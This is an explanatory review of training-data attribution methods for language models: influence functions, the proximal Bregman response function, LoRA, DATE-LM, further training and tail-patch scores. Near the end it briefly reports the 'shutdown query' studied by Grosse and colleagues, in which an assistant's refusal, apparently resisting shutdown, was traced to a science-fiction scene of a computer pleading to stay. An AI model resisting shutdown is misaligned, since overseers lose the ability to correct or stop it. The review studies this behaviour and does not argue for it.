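To test it, they fine-tuned models on 100 new random subsets from each of four instruction datasets. They compared AirRep with several other methods, including LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients, and GTE-Small, the general-purpose text encoder that AirRep started from:

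| Dataset | AirRep | LoGra | GTE-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.009 |
| Alpaca | 0.226 | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Tulu | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.011 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.461 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Average | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.077 |

AirRep's lead comes almost entirely from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, which mixes safe and unsafe responses, text similarity alone does as well as LoGra. A high score on that dataset may therefore be weak evidence that a method can trace effects that aren't visible in the wording.

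The comparison also bends the definition of the LDS. The standard score adds up one number per example, but AirRep scores a subset as a whole:

score(q, S) = e(q) · Σ αᵢ e(zᵢ), with αᵢ proportional to exp(|e(q) · e(zᵢ)|),

where e is the encoder's vector for a text. The weights αᵢ add up to one within the subset, so an example counts for less when the subset holds others more closely related to the query. With a plain average in place of these weights, AirRep's mean score falls to 0.198, barely above LoGra's. Most of its advantage thus comes from modelling joint effects. Adding similar weights to LoGra without any training hardly helped.

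Sun and colleagues then applied the encoder, still trained only on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, to Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, where it did about as well as the best gradient-based methods. To check this, they also had to fine-tune the larger models on subsets of the data, which is far more manageable than pretraining them again. They list the restriction to fine-tuning as one limitation of their work.

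### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model still takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing each original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A.

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 64 times fewer.

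The saving in computation is much smaller. Training still requires running every token through the model and passing gradients back through the frozen layers. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which removes about two of the six operations usually counted per parameter per token. The larger benefit is in memory, both for training and for attribution. Quirke and colleagues note that storing gradients only for the added matrices makes the record for each example orders of magnitude smaller.

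Quirke and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly text on biosecurity. The model's developers had filtered material related to biological weapons out of its pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues then used MAGIC to score each fine-tuning token by its effect on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

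This is good evidence that the top-ranked tokens mattered, and it took a few retrainings instead of hundreds. It doesn't test the order of the other 90% or compare MAGIC with another method. The case is also unusually clean because, due to the filtering, the model had learned little of the relevant material before fine-tuning. An ordinary model would already have much of that knowledge in θ₀.

LoRA also changes the ground truth, because it allows only the weight changes that its thin matrices can produce. A training example that requires a larger change may have less effect than it would in full fine-tuning. An attribution method that scores well against LoRA runs therefore needs a separate check before its score is applied to full fine-tuning.

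### Testing the top-ranked examples on practical tasks

Jiao and colleagues avoid the hundreds of retrainings in another way. In their benchmark, DATE-LM, each method ranks the training examples, and the evaluation then tests whether the highest-ranked ones are useful for a practical purpose. There are four tasks:

| Task | Training stage | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining selection | 200 more steps from a partly pretrained checkpoint | Accuracy after training on the selected text |
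| Fine-tuning selection | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Accuracy after training on the selected examples |
| Toxicity filtering | Fine-tuning | Whether the known unsafe examples rank highest |
| Factual attribution | Fine-tuning | Whether the examples that support a fact rank highest |

For pretraining selection, the model has 1 billion parameters and the checkpoints come from steps 10,000 and 30,000. Each selected set holds 100,000 examples of web text. All the methods beat random selection, but only by about one percentage point or less in average accuracy over seven tests. From the later checkpoint, random selection gave 49.8% and the best method gave 50.6%. The best method was a classifier that rates how educational a text is and doesn't use attribution.

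The fine-tuning experiments selected training examples for Llama 3 8B, using three target tests that covered general knowledge, school mathematics and hard reasoning problems. Choosing examples whose gradients resemble those of the target test gave lower accuracy than random selection on all three. Comparing the model's internal representations worked somewhat better and took about half as much computation. The margins are hard to interpret because three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on the knowledge test.

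In the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity found them almost perfectly, reaching an average precision of 0.989 out of 1. When the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data, the score fell to 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had mostly detected the topic and style of the unsafe examples.

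Word overlap can also make the factual task too easy. Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced names in the training texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a search for matching words would no longer find the evidence. After this change, the top 50 results from gradient similarity included 58% of the supporting examples on Llama 3.2 1B, against 24% for keyword search. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity was no better than representation similarity.

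Two of these tasks score a method against labels, so they share the weakness of any retrieval test. Jiao and colleagues partly address this by retraining. Removing the 30 examples that LESS, a gradient method, ranked as most toxic made the model safer, and removing the top-ranked factual examples changed its answers.

### From fine-tuning data to pretraining data

The GPT-2 runs make three passes over their data, whereas a large pretraining run typically uses most of its text about once. In a single pass, the model may have partly forgotten an early document by the end. With three passes, every chunk appears again in the last third of the run, so its position matters less. Influence functions ignore position and assume that training has converged, so they probably look more accurate with repeated passes than they would with a single pass.

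Bae and colleagues found some evidence for this in small networks. They stopped training after only three epochs on two datasets with 30% of the labels corrupted. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, although they had done better in the normal experiments. The corrupted labels may account for part of the change. SOURCE did best in both settings, which favours the substitute because it shows that some comparisons between methods hold when the length of training changes. Averaging over random data orders also evens out the effect of an example's position in either stage.

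The datasets also differ in scale. One chunk is about 0.04% of a GPT-2 training subset, but a text of the same length is one part in 4 billion of a 2-trillion-token corpus. The larger corpus will also contain many more near-copies, which makes single documents less important. The LDS partly avoids this problem because it compares large subsets. Information that a method loses by compressing gradients on a small dataset is probably lost on a large one too.

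But scale also limits which methods people can run. MAGIC and SOURCE, the two best methods in Bergson's fine-tuning benchmark, need checkpoints from during training. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, where only the final weights are available, these methods work only on fine-tuning, so outsiders can't apply them to the pretraining data. TrackStar had the lowest score, but they recommend it for very large datasets.

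The shared starting point probably makes attribution easier. Gradient-based methods approximate the effect of small changes to the trained weights, and a few hundred updates from the same checkpoint leave the models' weights fairly close together. Pretraining runs from random weights could end with very different weights, so a score of 0.46 on fine-tuning data may well overstate how well attribution would work on pretraining data. The ranking of methods could still hold, since most of the leading ones rely on the same kind of approximation and would all lose accuracy.

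Low seed noise helps mainly because it lets researchers measure scores accurately with few runs. More noise wouldn't by itself change the order of the methods on a query. It would matter more to someone investigating one existing model, because the average over seeds would describe that model less well.

Two experiments come closer to comparing the stages directly. Bae and colleagues trained image networks on one dataset and then another, removed data from the first stage only, and measured the effect on queries from the second. In one experiment, the first dataset contained digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and the second contained digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE, which can treat the stages separately, again did best, and with one training run it usually beat ten-model averages of the other methods. Influence functions and TRAK had to pool the two datasets. These experiments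 do test attribution to an earlier stage, but that stage lasted only 20 or 30 epochs and resembled pretraining only in that it came first.

DATE-LM covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, and its results differ between them. For selecting pretraining data, gradient similarity and representation similarity were practically tied, and both beat random selection by 0.4 to 0.8 points. For selecting fine-tuning data, gradient similarity did worse than representation similarity on all three tests, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. A developer who looked only at the fine-tuning results would have rejected gradient similarity for pretraining, where it did about as well as representation similarity but took more than twice the computation.

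The two tasks also use different models, data and selection rules. For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the rankings to make the selected text more varied, and reported each method at its best noise level, which may explain some of the gain over random selection. At other levels, some attribution methods did worse than random. The difference between the stages is a reason for caution about applying a ranking from one stage to the other, but too much else varied to show that the training stage caused it.

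## The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) replaces retraining as the standard for judging attribution methods. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) proposed it to explain why influence functions agree well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but badly for neural networks. Earlier researchers had treated the disagreement as a failure and called the estimates fragile. The 2022 paper argues that the estimates are mostly accurate for the PBRF, which measures how the finished model would shift if one example counted for less while its other predictions stayed roughly the same.

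### Five sources of disagreement

The argument starts with leave-one-out retraining and turns it into an influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing each time.

Leave-one-out retraining starts from the original random weights, which is called a cold start. An influence function describes small movements around the trained weights, so it is closer to retraining from those weights, called a warm start. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, and both kinds of retraining end there. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches.

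Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and two training examples. The first example has its lowest loss when a + b = 1, and the second when a − b = 1. Training on both examples gives a = 1 and b = 0. Cold-start retraining without the second example gives a = b = 0.5, so a − b falls from 1 to 0. Warm-start retraining leaves the weights unchanged, because they already fit the first example perfectly, and so it shows no effect on a − b.

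Adding damping, also called regularization strength, to the curvature has the same effect as penalizing the squared distance from the trained weights. A damped influence function therefore describes warm-start retraining that stays close to those weights.

Training usually stops before the loss converges to a minimum. If someone then removes an example and continues training, the weights change partly because the example is gone and partly because training lasted longer. Bae and colleagues (2022) treat the second effect as a nuisance and remove it by replacing the ordinary training loss with one that the trained model already minimizes. The result is the PBRF.

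**Linearization.** As an example's weight falls from full to zero, the parameters that minimize the new loss follow a curve. The influence function approximates that curve by its tangent line at the starting point.

**Solver error.** Even the linear approximation requires multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a very large matrix. LiSSA, the standard algorithm in 2022, approximates this product through thousands of repeated multiplications, and stopping early leaves an error.

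The 2022 paper counts only the last two as errors. It calls the first three "gaps" because each replaces the original question with a slightly different one.

### How much each source contributes

To measure the five sources, Bae and colleagues (2022) trained each network on its full dataset and then removed 20 random examples, one at a time. The cold-start runs used the original initial weights and, for as long as the original training had lasted, the original batch order. They then continued for half as long again. All the other versions began from the trained weights and ran for half the original number of epochs. The size of each source is the average distance between the outputs of two neighbouring versions on the training set:

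| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

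FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing, an autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. The outputs have different scales, so only the proportions within a row are meaningful. For every neural network on images or regression data, the three gaps make up more than 99% of the sum of the five distances. For the transformer, the only language model, they make up about 95%. Non-convergence is the largest of its five distances, as expected, since training stopped after 10 epochs to avoid overfitting.

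The next table compares the influence function's predictions of the change in test loss with the changes that three of the versions produced. All five networks were trained on a tenth of MNIST, and each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation:

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
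| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The difference between the PBRF column and the other two is too large to be chance. The individual values are less reliable, because two unrelated quantities measured at 20 points would typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.93 but its Spearman correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that a few examples with large effects account for most of the agreement. These comparisons cover only image networks, and further ones cover two regression datasets. The 2022 paper gives no such correlation for the transformer, where linearization and solver errors were largest.

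The near-zero cold-start correlations probably make influence functions look less related to retraining than they are. Each correlation uses a single retraining run per removed example, and seed noise can hide the effect of removing one example. Fixing the initial weights and the batch order removes some of this noise, but small differences early in training can still grow. EK-FAC's LDS in Vary and colleagues' experiments shows that influence functions do contain information about retraining, which comparisons with single leave-one-out runs can easily miss.

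### The objective, term by term

Write h(θ, x) for the network's prediction on input x with weights θ, and θˢ for the trained weights. L(y, t) is the loss when the prediction is y and the target is t. For training example i, with trained prediction yˢ, the Bregman divergence is

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yˢ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ).

On a plot of the loss against the prediction, the divergence is the height of the curve at the new prediction y above the tangent line at yˢ. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, are both convex in the prediction, so the curve never falls below its tangent. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero when the prediction hasn't changed.

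For half the squared error, the formula simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the target. For cross-entropy, minimizing the divergence is equivalent to training on the trained model's predicted probabilities instead of the real next token. If the trained model gave the correct next token a probability of 30%, ordinary training would push that towards 100%, while the divergence penalizes any move away from 30%.

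The PBRF for a training example z, with input x and target t, is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(h(θ, x), t) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on all N training examples close to those of the trained model. The second term reduces the weight of z by ε. It has a minus sign, so minimizing it raises the loss on z. Setting ε = 1/N corresponds to removing z completely. The third term keeps the model's weights close to θˢ, and λ is the damping constant.

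Before any down-weighting, ε is 0 and the second term vanishes. The other two terms can't be negative and are both zero at θˢ, so the trained model minimizes the objective no matter how early training stopped. This isn't true of the ordinary training loss, which more training would usually lower further.

This choice also makes the link to influence functions exact. The curvature of a neural network's loss has two parts. One comes from the shape of the loss as the prediction changes, and the other from the way the prediction itself bends as the weights change. The slope of the loss multiplies the second part, and for the divergence that slope is zero at θˢ. Only the first part remains. It is called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, and people were already using it in place of the full Hessian because it never has negative curvature. As ε rises from zero, the weights start to move at the rate

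(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z),

which is the damped influence function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly describes the Gauss-Newton version as the exact influence for the PBRF. "Exact" refers only to this initial rate of change. Removing an example requires going all the way to ε = 1/N, and the straight line may have left the curve by then.

### An example with ten data points

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input. Nine of the ten training targets are 0 and the other is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.10, but training stopped at 0.06.

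Removing the last example and retraining to convergence moves θ from 0.06 to 0, a change of −0.06. This change combines two effects. Finishing the training on all ten examples would have raised θ by 0.04, to 0.10. Removing the example lowers the minimum by 0.10, to 0. Reading −0.06 as the effect of removal would therefore underestimate that effect by 40%.

With no damping, the PBRF minimizes

½(θ − 0.06)² − (1/10) × ½(θ − 1)².

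Setting the slope to zero gives (θ − 0.06) − 0.1(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = −0.04/0.9 ≈ −0.044, a change of about −0.104 from 0.06. For the influence function, the curvature of the average loss is 1 and the gradient of the last example's loss at 0.06 is 0.06 − 1 = −0.94. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and then by ten gives a change of −0.094.

The influence function falls 10% short of the PBRF because it ignores that removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. The curvature drops from 1 to 0.9, so the same push moves the weight further. The PBRF differs slightly from −0.10 because it uses the last example's gradient at 0.06, which is a little larger than the gradient at 0.10.

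Removing more data makes both differences worse. Suppose four of the zeros go as well, so that half of the data is missing:

| Change in θ | Last example removed | Last example and four zeros removed |
|---|---|---|
| From one minimum to the other | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Retraining to convergence from 0.06 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| PBRF | −0.104 | −0.140 |
| Influence function | −0.094 | −0.070 |

The influence function now gives only half of the PBRF's change. Bae and colleagues (2022) saw the same pattern in a network trained on a tenth of MNIST, where linearization error rose sharply as they removed more data.

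In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this error for groups of examples, using the PBRF as their reference. Their correction accounts for the curvature that is lost when the examples are removed. In the ten-point case, this would reproduce the PBRF exactly. For real networks, they divide the group into clusters of examples with similar estimated effects on the weights, then adjust how much each cluster contributes. The method predicts the PBRF's changes in test loss better than the ordinary sum of influences does. They also find that the sum tends to be less accurate when the examples' influences differ widely, for example when large positive and negative effects cancel.

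The models are small: a logistic regression, a simple network on MNIST, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. In the ten-point table, when the group grew from one example to five, the PBRF moved from −0.104 to −0.140 while the distance between the two minima stayed at −0.100. So for a large group, a method can get closer to the PBRF while getting further from the effect of removing the data.

### Computing a PBRF and what it costs

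To compute a PBRF, a researcher copies the trained model and trains the copy to minimize the new objective. At each step, both models make predictions on a batch of training data. The objective is the difference between the two sets of predictions, minus the weighted loss on z, plus the penalty on the weights. Once the copy has converged, the change in its loss on the query is the PBRF's measure of z's influence.

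In the 2022 paper, the copy trained for half as many epochs as the original model, usually with a tenth of the learning rate. Each removed example took about half a training run, so 20 examples took about as much training as 10 full runs. Running the original model alongside the copy adds roughly a third to the computation of each step, unless the researcher stores the original's predictions.

At that rate, the PBRF still takes a lot of compute for a pretraining run. For the 7-billion-parameter example, half a run takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP per removed example. Testing 500 examples would take the equivalent of 250 full runs, as much as computing an LDS with five seeds per subset. But a much shorter run may be enough, because removing one document out of billions barely moves the minimum, so the copy starts very close to the new one. The number of steps a large model needs has to be found by experiment,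 and stopping too soon gives an inaccurate reference.

The PBRF has advantages besides any saving in training time. It requires only the final weights and the training data, so somebody who didn't train the model can compute it. Every copy starts from the same trained model, so there are no random initial weights to average over. The solution for a removed group can also be used for any number of queries. Choi and colleagues solve the problem once for each group and use the resulting weights for all 100 of their test examples.

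### Checking EK-FAC on language models

The best-known use of the PBRF is in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic project that computed influences for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, so the method needed a check. The team checked it against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute and, according to the 2022 argument, is a poor match for what influence functions approximate.

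Grosse and colleagues first tested their influence estimates on networks small enough for the PBRF to be computed accurately: two-hidden-layer networks on regression data, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In each case, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss of a test example, computed the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF, and averaged it over 10 test examples. They repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries.

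Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain product of gradients, which ignores curvature. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the plain product did, and they describe EK-FAC as closely aligned with the PBRF. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one. For the language model, the sequences EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while the plain product's had no noticeable connection to it.

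The check on the language model is weaker than the ones on small networks. Grosse and colleagues approximated the language model's PBRF with many training steps, and they warn that nobody can be confident of solving the problem accurately for a large model. An inaccurate reference lowers the correlations, just as seed noise lowers the LDS, so the ranking of the three methods is more trustworthy than the correlation values.

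They went on to study models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest is 64 times the size of the largest model in the PBRF check. It also needed an extra approximation to fit in memory, one that splits each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks and ignores the connections between them. On the 810-million-parameter model, this slightly reduced the correlation with full EK-FAC. That test compared one approximation with another, and only on the smallest of the four models. The project's comparisons of influence across model sizes therefore rely on a method whose accuracy was known only for small models.

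Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they test how well EK-FAC matches the PBRF but not how well the PBRF captures what happens in training, which is a larger gap. They expect influence functions to miss some important events, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that work together to perform a task) and large reorganizations of what the network has learned. Influence functions describe small movements around the final weights, so they cannot represent a case where the model would never have formed a circuit without certain data.

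### A standard built around the method

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's objective is "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". They prefer further training, which uses a standard loss.

The mathematics supports the objection. Replacing the network and its loss with their simplest local approximations turns the PBRF into the influence function by construction. The damping constant λ makes the problem worse because it appears in both the method and the standard used to evaluate it. As λ grows, the penalty on the weights dominates, and both the PBRF and the influence function approach a plain gradient step of size ε/λ. They then agree almost perfectly, regardless of what the results of retraining would be. In the MNIST experiments of the 2022 paper, stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Researchers therefore can't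 use the PBRF to choose how much damping to apply, although that choice can triple a method's LDS.

The PBRF is also not a fair test for methods that estimate something other than the PBRF. On MNIST, influence functions correlated strongly with the PBRF but barely with cold-start retraining, so a method that predicted those retraining runs perfectly would probably fail a PBRF test. A low score is not evidence against SOURCE or MAGIC, which estimate the effects of data during training.

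The PBRF is useful because comparing an influence estimate with a retrained model doesn't show why the two disagree. The cause might be a crude approximation of the curvature, a bug in the gradient code, or a difference between what the estimate and retraining measure. Bae and colleagues (2022) point out that improving the solver requires a target that isolates the solver's mistakes. The PBRF is such a target, and the plain gradient product's poorer scores show that not every method matches it well. Wei and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to call the PBRF a gold standard for attribution, as the 2022 paper does, but it has little force against using the PBRF to check a calculation.

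A high correlation with the PBRF justifies using influence functions for tasks in which the PBRF itself is useful. Bae and colleagues (2022) tested one such task by giving random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set. They ranked the images by how much removing each one would change the loss on that same image. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions were also effective at finding them.

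The PBRF does not justify conclusions about a model that never saw the data. In the two-weight example, the PBRF for the second training example is zero with any positive damping, because the trained model fits that example perfectly and its gradient is zero. But training without the example from the start changes a − b from 1 to 0. The same could happen with a passage that a language model has memorized.

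The same limit applies to the shutdown query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. If EK-FAC is as accurate at that size as at 810 million parameters, nudging the finished model to fit the scene slightly better would make the assistant's refusal more likely. This does not establish that a model trained without the scene would have answered differently, since other stories about reluctant computers might well have had the same effect.

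The size of the scores needs separate evidence too. Grosse and colleagues interpret an influence score as the rise in a response's log-probability from adding one more copy of a sequence to the training set. Scores above 0.1, which would make the response about 10% more likely, were rare, so they infer that the responses they studied drew on many training sequences rather than a handful. The inference may be right, but the PBRF check doesn't support it, because the check uses a Pearson correlation, which, like the LDS, doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores.

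## Further training and the one-step test

In December 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative to the PBRF. Researchers keep training the finished model on its ordinary loss, with and without an example, and compare the results. A related test takes only one training step, so it can be used on models with billions of parameters.

### Training with and without an example

The model's sensitivity to an example z is the query's loss after more training without z, minus its loss after more training on all the data, averaged over seeds. Suppose the query's loss starts at 2.00 and falls to 1.90 after more training on all the data, but only to 1.93 after more training without z. The sensitivity is then +0.03, so z was slightly useful. Comparing 1.93 with the starting loss of 2.00 would wrongly suggest that the model is better off without z, because that difference includes the effect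 of training for longer. The subtraction removes this effect, while the PBRF removes it by changing the training loss.

Wei and colleagues note that a 2021 paper calling influence functions fragile also used further training as its ground truth, to save computation. But the 2021 paper didn't average over seeds or subtract the effect of the extra training.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from the order in which the extra training visits the data. To reduce it further, Wei and colleagues leave z in the data and subtract L(z)/n from the loss on every batch, where n is the number of training examples. With batches of size B, z appears in one batch per epoch, with a weight of 1/B. An epoch has n/B batches, so the subtractions add up to (n/B) × (1/n) = 1/B and roughly cancel z's contribution. The result then depends less on which batch contains z.

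On two datasets, subtracting the full-data result left an error that shifted all the scores together, by an amount that varied between epochs. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtract the average over all the leave-one-out runs instead. The resulting scores are relative, so if every tested example helped the query equally, all of them would score zero.

### How well gradient methods predict the result

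They ran the experiment on six datasets. Four are tables of data on concrete strength, building energy use, credit risk and personal income, for which they trained small networks with two hidden layers. The other two are CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9, and SST-2, a set of texts labelled as positive or negative, with a fine-tuned BERT. They left out one example at a time, 100 for each table and 50 for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and repeated each run with 100 seeds. The learning rate was a tenth of the original.

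They then compared these scores with the estimates of eight gradient-based methods using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two lists of scores divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It equals 1 if the lists differ only in overall scale and is near 0 if they are unrelated.

The plain dot product of two gradients agreed well with further training at first, but the agreement weakened as training continued. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or a similar solver agreed more steadily, and sometimes improved with more training, but they never agreed as closely as the dot product did at its best. DataInf, a faster approximation to influence functions, behaved almost exactly like the dot product. Adding curvature therefore seems to help a method predict the effects of longer training, but to make it less accurate over the first few steps.

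All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, further training gave nearly every example a score close to zero, with only one or two clear exceptions at either end. The same two training texts, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects on almost all the test sentences. BERT had already been trained on the data 19 times, so it had probably learned most of the other examples too well for one more pass to matter. Because so few scores differ clearly from zero, the cosine similarity depends on one or two examples.

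Agreement rose with the number of seeds, mostly within the first 10 or 20. Wei and colleagues see this as support for averaging. But as with the LDS, some rise was expected because averaging over more seeds reduces noise. The result is better evidence that 10 to 20 seeds are enough than that the average is the right thing to measure.

The scores are useful for at least one task, finding mislabeled examples. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the tested examples, then scored the examples using one epoch of further training. The probability that a random flipped example ranked as more suspicious than a random correct one was 0.995 for SST-2, 0.76 for credit risk and 0.63 for income, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

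On the concrete and energy data, the gradient-based estimates that matched further training had almost no correlation with leave-one-out retraining from scratch. Seed noise may explain part of the low correlation, but the difference between the two results is another reason to treat sensitivity and contribution as separate quantities.

Further training also becomes impractical for large models. The BERT experiment took 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 GPU-hours. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, one more epoch would take as much compute as pretraining did. A run of 1,000 steps with 4 million tokens per batch would take 0.2% as much, but testing 50 examples with 10 seeds each would still take about as much compute as pretraining.

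But removing the document would barely change the result of such a short run. If the training set holds 4 billion texts, subtracting 1/n of one text's loss from each of 1,000 batches removes less than a millionth of one batch's weight in total, and rounding errors would probably be larger than the effect. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right, since the effect may be unmeasurable after too little training, and the result may no longer describe the original model after too much.

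### The tail-patch score

One way to get a measurable effect is to train the model for one step on a single document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* on a model with 8 billion parameters. They had trained it for two epochs on C4, which contains 365 million passages of English web text, or 160 billion tokens. Their queries were 5,415 facts, each written as a prompt and an answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" followed by "USA".

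To score an attribution method on a query, they:

1. take the 10 training examples that the method ranks highest;
2. start from the final checkpoint and take one training step on one of those examples, with the pretraining settings;
3. measure how much the probability of the answer has changed;
4. repeat this from the same checkpoint for the other nine examples and average the results.

The tail-patch score is the average over all the queries. Testing one method takes 54,150 steps. If each step processes one passage of at most 2,048 tokens, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the pretraining compute.

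Chang and colleagues compared their own attribution method, TrackStar, with several others. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Gecko is a text encoder that compares texts by meaning. The methods searched either 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences or all of C4. Recall in this table is the share of facts for which the top 10 results include a text that states the fact:

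| Method | Recall, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Recall, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Plain gradient product | 0.114 | +0.35% | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar finds raise the answer's probability more than twice as much. Even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raise it by only 0.52%.

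Part of the explanation is that a text can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. For the prompt that asks whom Disneyland is named after, TrackStar's top result was a passage about Gerlaw City, a town named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage doesn't mention Disney, but it has the same sentence pattern. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different Ethiopian, also called Alemayehu. Such passages may strengthen the model's tendency to guess a country or city from a name. Of the C4 results, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name.

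Another reason is that the model may already know the fact. One training step on a Wikipedia sentence stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.32% for facts the model got right, compared with 1.10% for facts it got wrong. The sentence that taught the model a fact may therefore have a low tail-patch score.

Some top results are noise. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, TrackStar returned a page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times. A training step on that page might well make "English" more likely after any question about languages. This would register as success in the tail-patch score, which measures only the effect on the target answer, not on the model's other predictions.

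*Under the Influence* (2026) similarly objects that evaluations on pretraining data, including Chang and colleagues', don't explicitly verify that high-scoring examples have the property relevant to the model's behaviour. An example may score highly because of some other feature it shares with the query. The objection is a little harsh on Chang and colleagues, who did check whether each result stated the fact, but it applies to the tail-patch score on its own.

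### What one step measures

A Taylor expansion shows what the test measures. Suppose the step uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, so that the weights move from θ to θ − η∇L(z). The query's loss becomes

f(θ − η∇L(z)) = f(θ) − η ∇f(q)ᵀ∇L(z) + ½ η² ∇L(z)ᵀ H_q ∇L(z) + …,

where H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. If the step is small, the terms with η² and higher powers are negligible. The fall in the query's loss is then the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, and it involves neither the rest of the training set nor anything that happened earlier in training. Wei and colleagues get the same product when they expand further training to first order, which explains why it matched their experiments best at the start.

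Chang and colleagues measure probability instead of loss. If f is the total loss on the answer, its probability is p = exp(−f), and the rise in probability is about p × η × ∇f(q)ᵀ∇L(z). For a one-token answer, the gradient also contains a factor of 1 − p, so other things being equal, the rise is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The average over queries therefore depends mostly on answers the model is unsure about.

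According to this formula, the plain gradient product should be the best possible method for the test, but it scored only +0.04% on C4, far below BM25.

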